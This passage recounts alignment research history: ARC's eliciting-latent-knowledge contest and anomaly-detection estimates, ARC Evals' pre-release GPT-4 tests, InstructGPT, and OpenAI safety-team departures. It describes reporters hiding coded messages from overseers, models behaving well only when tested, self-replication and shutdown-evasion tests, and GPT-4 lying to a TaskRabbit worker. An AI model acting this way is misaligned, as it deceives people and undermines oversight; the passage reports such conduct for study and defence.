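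The thief example is contrived, and a real network might never learn such a shortcut. But ARC wanted a method with no plausible way to fail, so one coherent story of failure was enough to require a new proposal from the builder. Other ideas failed too. Penalising complicated reporters, for instance, helps only while translation is simpler than imitating a person, and translation could become very complicated if the predictor's model of the world were large and strange enough.

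Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution to the worst case existed, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

### The prize contest

ARC opened the game to the public in early 2022. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a promising training method. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

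ARC gave a prize to any proposal it thought could overcome all the counterexamples it had already listed. It then described a new counterexample that defeated the proposal, so a prize did not mean that somebody had solved ELK.

The most popular prize-winning idea was to train the reporter to be useful to a second AI that tries to guess the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers would help because they contain real information about the vault, whereas a human simulator's answers contain only what people would have believed anyway. But a dishonest reporter could pass on the same information in code. For example, people don't know what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so the reporter could hide a message in its answers about that while still giving the false answer about the diamond. Obvious versions of this trick are easy to block, but ARC could not rule out subtler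 ones, because whenever tampering is possible, there are many things people can't determine from the footage.

Sam Marks won a prize for another idea, based on a thief who gets faster at putting a screen in front of the camera. The thief takes one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until by the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The vault is in almost the same state after the ninth and tenth attempts, so a direct translator would give almost the same answer about both, while a human simulator would switch abruptly from "no" to "yes". Marks therefore proposed penalising sudden changes of answer. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Inserting "not" is a tiny change to a sentence but reverses its meaning, so with that predictor an honest reporter would also change its answers abruptly.

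ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This could mean that ARC had already identified most of the promising approaches, or that everyone was considering the same limited set. One objection at the time was that the worst-case standard ruled out the most promising solutions. Training data never fully determine what a network learns, so any solution has to assume something about the network's structure, and no useful assumption will hold for every possible network.

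The contest was more successful at finding people. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest*, that was its main purpose, when ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton as a winner. He was then a researcher at OpenAI and is now ARC's vice president of research. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member, and Beth Barnes, who soon started ARC's evaluations team, also won prizes.

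### Estimating without proof

Before the end of 2022, ARC shifted from looking mainly for indirect signs that a reporter was dishonest to looking for a mathematical explanation of why a network behaves as it does. It set out the idea in the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, whose subject it called an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK.

A proof is the strictest kind of explanation. A proof that a model never does anything catastrophic would be ideal, but ARC doubts that anyone can find such proofs for large neural networks. A heuristic argument is a less strict way to estimate a quantity from what is known about its structure, assuming that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. New information can overturn the estimate, but not a valid proof.

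The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple numerical example. Suppose a detector classes a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Testing the model on random inputs would take about a billion billion runs to produce one catastrophe, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. If the first two conditions turn out to always occur together, the estimated probability rises to 10⁻¹², a million times higher. The accuracy of a heuristic argument therefore depends on which connections its author has noticed.

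ARC expects that an algorithm would use these explanations to make estimates, and does not expect people to read them. An explanation of a large network might be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible. Chris Olah's interpretability group at Anthropic, by contrast, looks for parts of a network that people can understand.

In the vault example, such an explanation might expose a model that behaves normally for an abnormal reason. The predictor ordinarily forecasts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is on the pedestal and light from it reaches the lens. Suppose researchers have an explanation that captures this chain of causes. When the system proposes a new plan and the forecast video again shows the diamond, an algorithm checks whether the same explanation still accounts for the picture. If the picture comes from a recording and the pedestal is empty, the explanation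 fails and the algorithm raises an alarm. Nobody needs to understand the recording or to have anticipated the trick.

The same check might catch a model that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. ARC calls this method mechanistic anomaly detection. An obvious difficulty is that harmless changes, such as replacing the camera, would also change the reason for the picture, and an alarm that went off for every such change would soon be useless.

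### Results in 2025 and 2026

For some years ARC had no good way to tell how well this research was going. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that ARC used to have "no particular benchmark" for its estimates. The lack of a benchmark somewhat undercuts the ELK report's claim that ARC's methods had a strong feedback loop, although that claim was about the game with counterexamples. In 2025 ARC set itself the benchmark of doing better than running a network on random inputs and averaging the results.

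The purpose of this work is to find rare disasters. A company could build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs likely to trigger it, and train the model not to produce such outputs. But random testing will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in a billion runs, while an estimate based on the network's structure might catch it.

ARC calls its main conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any network M there is a reasonably short explanation from which an algorithm can produce an estimate G of the network's average output E[M], such that

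(G − E[M])² ≤ ε² · Var[M]

Here Var[M] is the variance of the output across different inputs, and ε sets the permitted error. The algorithm may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. At ε = 0.01, it may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its estimate must be within a hundredth of the output's standard deviation of the true average. Averaging 10,000 random runs is typically that accurate, so the principle requires the algorithm to be at least as good as random testing. ARC hopes that a method that meets this standard on every network will do far better than random testing on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

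The first version of the principle allowed the explanation to simply state the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring good estimates, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more practical version, finding the explanation takes at most about as long as training the network. This could double the cost of training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

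ARC reported in 2025 that it had met the standard for some mathematical test problems, such as estimating how often a random point satisfies a long list of random constraints. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises a later paper containing its first full result for neural networks. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common kind, with random weights.

Many networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For example, if the input to one of these units follows a standard bell curve, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This average can be calculated without running the unit, whereas averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. ARC's algorithm does something similar for a whole network. It starts with the averages, variances and correlations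 of the inputs, estimates what they become after the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

For networks of a fixed depth, the algorithm is faster than random sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The results for rare events matter more for safety. With the computing budget for a million random runs, sampling gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in a million, but ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer than that to within 30 percent.

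A network with random weights has not been trained, however, so it contains no learned behaviour to uncover. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to keep the estimates accurate as training changes the network, which ARC expects to be much harder. The algorithm also performs poorly on deep networks, and it often runs more slowly than sampling despite doing less arithmetic, because ARC has not optimised the software.

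In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a public contest on network depth. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The second stage opened on 18 June with networks of 32 layers instead of eight and a total of more than $150,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

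ARC has made much less progress on trained networks. It has published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, whereas the largest language models have trillions. The largest AlgZoo network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to a summary of *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*.

### Christiano's bet and its critics

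Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, when it had five full-time researchers, including him. He explained his return in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, slowing AI down would give people months or years, and they would need another method ready to use in that time. He considers ARC's approach the most promising backup.

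The approach depends on two claims. The first is that everything a computer program reliably does has an explanation that somebody could in principle find. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising patterns eventually. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. The argument for it is that if training can discover how to solve mathematics problems, a similar search should be able to discover why the solution works.

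He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. That is a tiny change for a research programme but a large one for five researchers, if the estimate is roughly right. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

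One reader objected to the idea that existing methods might "scale" to superhuman AI when they already fail to make current systems do what people intend. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant only that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He thought companies could push existing methods much harder than they do. He also conceded that this is one of the main arguments against working at ARC. If existing methods would work when applied properly, the greatest danger is that companies will apply them badly, and a new theory would do little to prevent that.

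Another reader asked what use an unreadable explanation of, for example, a chess program would be. Christiano answered that an algorithm with a good explanation of the program could estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position. The estimate would drop in games where the program was not trying to win, though ARC's method would never produce the statement "the program is not trying to win". For a more dangerous system, people could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. He expects that probability to jump when the system starts trying to take over.

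Christiano admits that his answer is "far from bulletproof" because a sufficiently clever system might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. This is much the same difficulty as the one about the diamond, since an estimate of what investigators will find is still an estimate of what people will observe. ARC would eventually have to define its questions in terms of the causes behind the observations. It has ideas about how to do this but has not worked on them much recently, because Christiano thinks finding explanations at all will probably be harder.

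The most philosophical objection is that alignment is not a fact about a network. Whether an assistant has served somebody well depends on what the person meant, what they were mistaken about and who else was affected, and analyzing the network's calculations cannot settle those questions. This is right as a general point, but the ELK report partly answered it by sticking to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room or whether people are alive. Christiano and colleagues thought that people who could get true answers to such questions might be able to choose safe plans without first defining human values. An AI that hides a theft is dangerous under almost any account of what people want, so ARC's research could prevent some of the worst outcomes without settling what a good assistant is.

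### Testing models before release

ARC's other programme evaluated what models could do. Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, set up the evaluations team, known as ARC Evals, in 2022. METR's page on Christiano describes it as a project that ARC incubated.

The team wanted to know whether a language model could survive on its own. It would have to earn money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and avoid being shut down. If a model cannot do these things, it matters less for the moment whether it would try to, so the team could learn something useful without solving ELK.

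OpenAI gave the team early versions of GPT-4 to test before it released the model in March 2023. The testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass tasks to copies of itself. They then gave it tasks that could help it copy itself and gather resources, such as installing a language model on a new server, sending a deceptive email to a particular person, and hiring people online. OpenAI reported in the safety document it published with the model that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help.

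In one famous episode, GPT-4 tried to get a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this, then replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had set up the situation and operated the web browser for the model, though people often retell the story as if it had acted alone. The episode showed that GPT-4 could deceive a person in pursuit of a task, but it did not show that the model could escape.

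The team also tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude and reached much the same conclusion. For a longer report that August, it gave four agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models twelve tasks, and they completed only the easiest. The testers cautioned that they had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4 for the tasks or test the version OpenAI finally released, and that a model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with better ones. They thought companies would have to check more capable models carefully.

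Tests like these are of little use if a company can ignore a bad result. The team's answer was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to pause when its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic consulted the team and published the first such policy in September 2023, a week before the team published its own proposal for the whole industry.

Some critics thought these policies would give companies an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. That October, Christiano argued that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, but would be useful in the meantime and could make good regulation more likely. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which gives the critics some support.

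The evaluations team left ARC in December 2023 and became an independent nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The split made sense because the evaluators needed engineers and the cooperation of AI companies, while ARC's theorists needed little more than time and whiteboards. It also made Christiano's position less awkward. He had run ARC while its staff tested models from OpenAI, which he had agreed not to criticise, and from Anthropic, whose trust he joined in 2023. Some of the problem remained while he was a board member and technical adviser at METR, but he no longer has any role there.

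METR is best known in 2026 for a measure it calls the time horizon, which reflects what an AI agent can do more than whether anyone can trust it. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the agent. The agent's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

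Only ARC's theoretical work follows directly from the reason Christiano gave for leaving OpenAI, and he returned to it five years later even though he thought it was unlikely to succeed. He had not mentioned testing models when he described his plans for ARC in 2021. ARC's other programme, evaluations, had more to do with governance, since it was meant to influence when companies release models or stop training them. Amodei had sought power over those decisions inside OpenAI by asking for a veto for his own team. Barnes's team had no power over any company, so it had to persuade companies to restrict themselves.

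## The human-feedback researchers who stayed at OpenAI or went elsewhere

Amodei and Christiano wrote the 2020 summarisation paper with seven colleagues, most of whom were still at OpenAI at the end of 2021. Those who stayed had done the same research under the same executives, so their choices help test the explanations given by those who left. That so many stayed, and that Jan Leike joined around that time, suggests OpenAI's faults were not obvious to everyone who cared about alignment.

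### Leike takes over

Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper at DeepMind, where he spent four years on RLHF and recursive reward modelling, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In recursive reward modelling, people train AI systems on tasks they can judge, then use those systems to help them judge harder tasks. Leike joined OpenAI in January 2021, a few weeks after Amodei's group resigned, and took over Christiano's team. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one commenter wondered what alignment research the company had left, and another replied that Leike had just arrived to lead it.

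In a series of posts on X in May 2024, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be "the best place in the world to do this research". He was criticising the company as he left, so he had little reason to flatter it. The December resignations evidently did not put him off, though he may have accepted the job before they happened and known little about the quarrels.

Leike and Christiano agreed that the main weakness of RLHF is that people can't always tell whether an AI has done what they wanted. ARC had illustrated this problem with its story of the diamond. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, Leike gave much the same reason for saying "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale".

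Christiano next wanted to find a method that would work on paper even in the worst case, while Leike wanted to run experiments. Leike thought checking work is usually easier than doing it, so people with AI assistants could supervise systems they could not supervise alone. He hoped AI would eventually do the alignment research. Their disagreement supports Christiano's account of his departure, since Leike, who had a different technical agenda, was glad to take the job Christiano gave up.

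### Summarising novels

In their first large project under Leike, the researchers tested whether AI could help people judge summaries of books. A person has to read a novel before judging a summary of it, which makes each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues avoided this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) by splitting the task into parts. Leike and Christiano both managed the team during the project, and the paper came out eight months after Christiano left.

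The researchers used a simple version of amplification. They cut each book into short passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one. They then joined the summaries in groups of about a dozen, had the same model summarise each group, and repeated this until they had a summary of the whole book. If each step makes the text ten times shorter, a 100,000-word novel becomes 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100. Labelers compared each summary only with the text the model had worked from, which at the higher levels was its own earlier summaries.

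For the test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and scored the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15 percent got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the labelers'.

Many of the summaries read like lists of events. When a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for a woman's hand in a dance, the model summarized it as a proposal of marriage because it had not seen the rest of the chapter. Splitting up a book also makes it hard to notice a small detail that matters 300 pages later, as in a detective story. Further training on the higher-level summaries did not help, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

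The paper also fills a gap left by Stiennon and colleagues, who had compared human feedback only with imitation of ordinary Reddit summaries. Here, the same trained labelers wrote the summaries that one model imitated and made the comparisons used to train the other. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and each comparison took a third as long as writing a summary. With half as much data, the two methods performed about equally well. So Christiano's later claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF looks more accurate for small datasets than for large ones, at least for this task.

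### InstructGPT

The team's other main project affected OpenAI's business much more. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. Leike told Fortune (2022) that if a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. The training had three stages:

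| Stage | What the labelers did | What the researchers trained | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation | Wrote good answers | GPT-3, to write answers like theirs | About 13,000 |
| 2. Reward model | Ranked four to nine answers to each prompt | A 6-billion-parameter model, to predict the rankings | 33,000 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | Nothing further | The model from stage 1, to score well with the reward model | 31,000 |

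Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 of them. Four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. But comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted, learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. They solved this by training it on all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

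In the third stage, they added a term to the usual reward and drift penalty:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(z)

Here π₀ is the model from the first stage, z is ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 was first trained on, and γ sets how much the model is rewarded for still predicting such text well. Without the new term, RLHF made the model worse on some standard tests, such as translating French and answering questions about a passage. The new term reversed most of these declines. A larger drift penalty did not fully reverse them and also lowered the reward.

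Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They judged how well each answer did what the customer wanted, and more than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, so the result does not mean the small model knew more. GPT-3 had abilities that customers could not easily use, and a fairly small amount of human feedback did more to fix this than making the model over a hundred times larger.

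At equal size, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Ryan Lowe and a colleague had each spent an hour competing to write that prompt, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT to the model that had been through only the first stage of training about 73 percent of the time. This is further evidence that imitation is not a near substitute for RLHF, though InstructGPT had also used more human labour.

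InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come entirely from the prompt. But it usually followed harmful instructions, because the labelers had put helpfulness first during training. When researchers asked it for toxic text, its output was far more toxic than GPT-3's. At about the same time, Anthropic was training its assistant to be harmless as well as helpful.

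Lowe and Leike led the InstructGPT team together. According to Christiano, some members of his team had started applying the summarisation results to products, and Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying customers in January 2022, after testing versions of it with them for more than a year.

Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that, for customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more for its money from alignment than from training larger models. The two training runs for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 percent of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3.

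### Did the departures slow the work down?

The team's publication record shows no slowdown after the departures. Its papers appeared in September 2019, September 2020 and September 2021, and the InstructGPT paper followed six months later. Customers were already testing early versions of InstructGPT around the time Amodei's group resigned. Christiano is credited on the paper for work he did before leaving, as is Amanda Askell, who went to Anthropic. Wu, Ouyang and Lowe, who knew the project well, stayed to finish it.

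Publication dates are only a rough guide, because papers come out months after the work is done, and some of what OpenAI published in 2021 was the work of its 2020 staff. Nobody can know how quickly OpenAI would have moved if everyone had stayed. Anthropic's founders included several of the people who knew most about training very large models, so their departure may have delayed OpenAI's next language model more than its research on human feedback.

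The departures may also have affected which research succeeded. By the spring of 2022, OpenAI was using RLHF in its products, while research on the harder problem of supervising work that people cannot judge had produced some mediocre book summaries. The team kept working on that problem, and later in 2022 Wu, Ouyang, Leike and others published a study of models that write critiques to help human judges. Progress might have been just as slow under Christiano, whose hopes for such methods had proved too optimistic.

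### Where the others went

Geoffrey Irving left for DeepMind in 2019, before the worst of the quarrels. He kept working on human feedback there and was a senior author on DeepMind's 2022 paper about Sparrow, a chat assistant trained on people's judgements and a list of rules. He later became chief scientist of the British government's AI Safety Institute.

In November 2023, while most of OpenAI's staff were demanding that the board bring back Altman, Irving wrote on X that Altman had always been nice to him during the two years he worked for him, but had "lied to me on various occasions" and had treated others worse, including close friends of Irving's. He did not say that this was why he had left. The friends may have included some of Anthropic's founders, so Irving is not a fully independent witness. But he was describing what Altman had done to him before 2020, and he had no share in a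 company founded by the people who left.

Daniel Ziegler went to Redwood Research, where he led a 2022 study of how to make a very rare failure even rarer, a problem that ordinary RLHF leaves unsolved. The researchers tried to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. They trained a classifier to reject such passages, paid contractors to find ones it missed, and retrained it on those. Contractors using a search tool could still find new failures afterward, but each one took them 26 minutes instead of 13. Ziegler later co-authored papers with former colleagues at both Anthropic and METR.

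In June 2024 he signed an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The signers argued that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that unusual corporate structures would not be enough to overcome those incentives. That criticism applies to Anthropic's trust as well as OpenAI's board.

Jeffrey Wu stayed at OpenAI until 2024. According to Leike's website, Wu co-wrote a study with Leike and Sutskever on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In April 2025, Wu and eleven other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the nonprofit's control of the company was essential to its mission. The eleven included Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, who had also worked on InstructGPT. Wu, Hilton and Wainwright had all stayed when Amodei left in 2020. They came to share a concern about governance,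 but OpenAI's plan to restructure gave them a reason for it that did not exist in 2020.

The careers of the other two are harder to trace. Long Ouyang was still at OpenAI for GPT-4 and is listed as an author of its technical report. Nisan Stiennon worked full-time on the book project for most of its duration, but he is not an author of the InstructGPT paper. Neither is known for criticising or defending OpenAI. They may have been content or private, or may have signed the same exit agreement as Christiano.

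### The promised 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Leike and Sutskever to learn within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised to devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike told 80,000 Hours that the figure included chips OpenAI had ordered as well as those it could already use. He took the promise as proof that the company was serious, and pointed out that nobody had forced it to make one. He was also confident that he could get more computing power if he had a good plan for using it.

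His team of about 25 people never got close to that amount. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though it was using far less than the promised share. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, by then chief technology officer, was among those who decided on them. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

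Farrow and Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in April 2026. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI's denial in that passage comes after the claim that it kept better hardware for profitable work, not after the 1 to 2 percent figure.

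The two percentages are not directly comparable. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its total later grew to 300,000, 5 percent of the original amount would be 5,000 chips, or less than 2 percent of the new total. Leike had also said the promised compute was for the problem, not necessarily for his team, so alignment work elsewhere in the company might count.

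These points would defend OpenAI better if its executives had made them at the time. According to the New Yorker, Murati told Leike to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said that, she was not promising to make up the difference later. Kahn's sources also said the team received far less than 20 percent even of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike called the superalignment team "a pretty effective retention tool", so the promise still had some value to the company.

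### Leike's resignation

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

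Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer statement, he and Brockman called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn read this as a preference for testing the models OpenAI was developing over theories about how to control future ones. The argument was therefore partly about research. Leike also believed in feedback loops, which the InstructGPT paper recommends, but he thought the company was spending too little on problems that had not yet arisen.

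Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic, which The Decoder called probably OpenAI's strongest competitor outside Google. He has co-led its Alignment Science team, according to a profile by MATS, a research training programme. His new team took up much the same questions as his old one, including how to align an AI that does alignment research. He had needed an employer that would give this work more support.

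### The complaints of 2020 and of 2024

Leike was not at OpenAI in 2020, so he cannot confirm what happened between Altman and Amodei, only whether something similar happened later. The story of the computing power resembles that of the merge-and-assist clause. In both, according to the critics, OpenAI made a public promise about safety, and the people relying on it later learned that it would not be kept.

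Some evidence also suggests continuity between the two dates. The New Yorker reported that in late 2022 Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman did not mention this to the board during hours of briefings. Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach was "completely ignored". In early 2024, Altman told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan for a vast chip company. Leike wrote to him, as Amodei might have done, urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved it.

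But Leike lacked chips, whereas Amodei had lacked the power to delay a release. OpenAI had given Amodei ten thousand chips for GPT-3 in 2020. By Leike's time, ChatGPT had made computing power much more valuable to OpenAI, and any chip his team used could not serve customers or train the next product. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and so lost the influence he had used on the team's behalf. A sixth said the team had been short of chips from the start.

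*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports posts in which Leike said that safety culture had declined over "the past years", but that his team had faced difficulties only in the past few months. Even the longer period does not necessarily go back to 2020. In the summer of 2023, he was still telling interviewers that OpenAI took the problem seriously.

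John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, gave a very different account. He took over as scientific lead for alignment after Leike resigned, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". He may have been tactful, and he had led alignment for only three months, but he had been at the company since it began.

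Leike's case is therefore stronger evidence about how OpenAI treated safety research once it had a hugely successful product than about why Amodei left. Irving is the better witness on Altman's honesty before 2020, because he was at OpenAI then. He had also worked on RLHF there, and his complaint was unrelated to how many chips he got.
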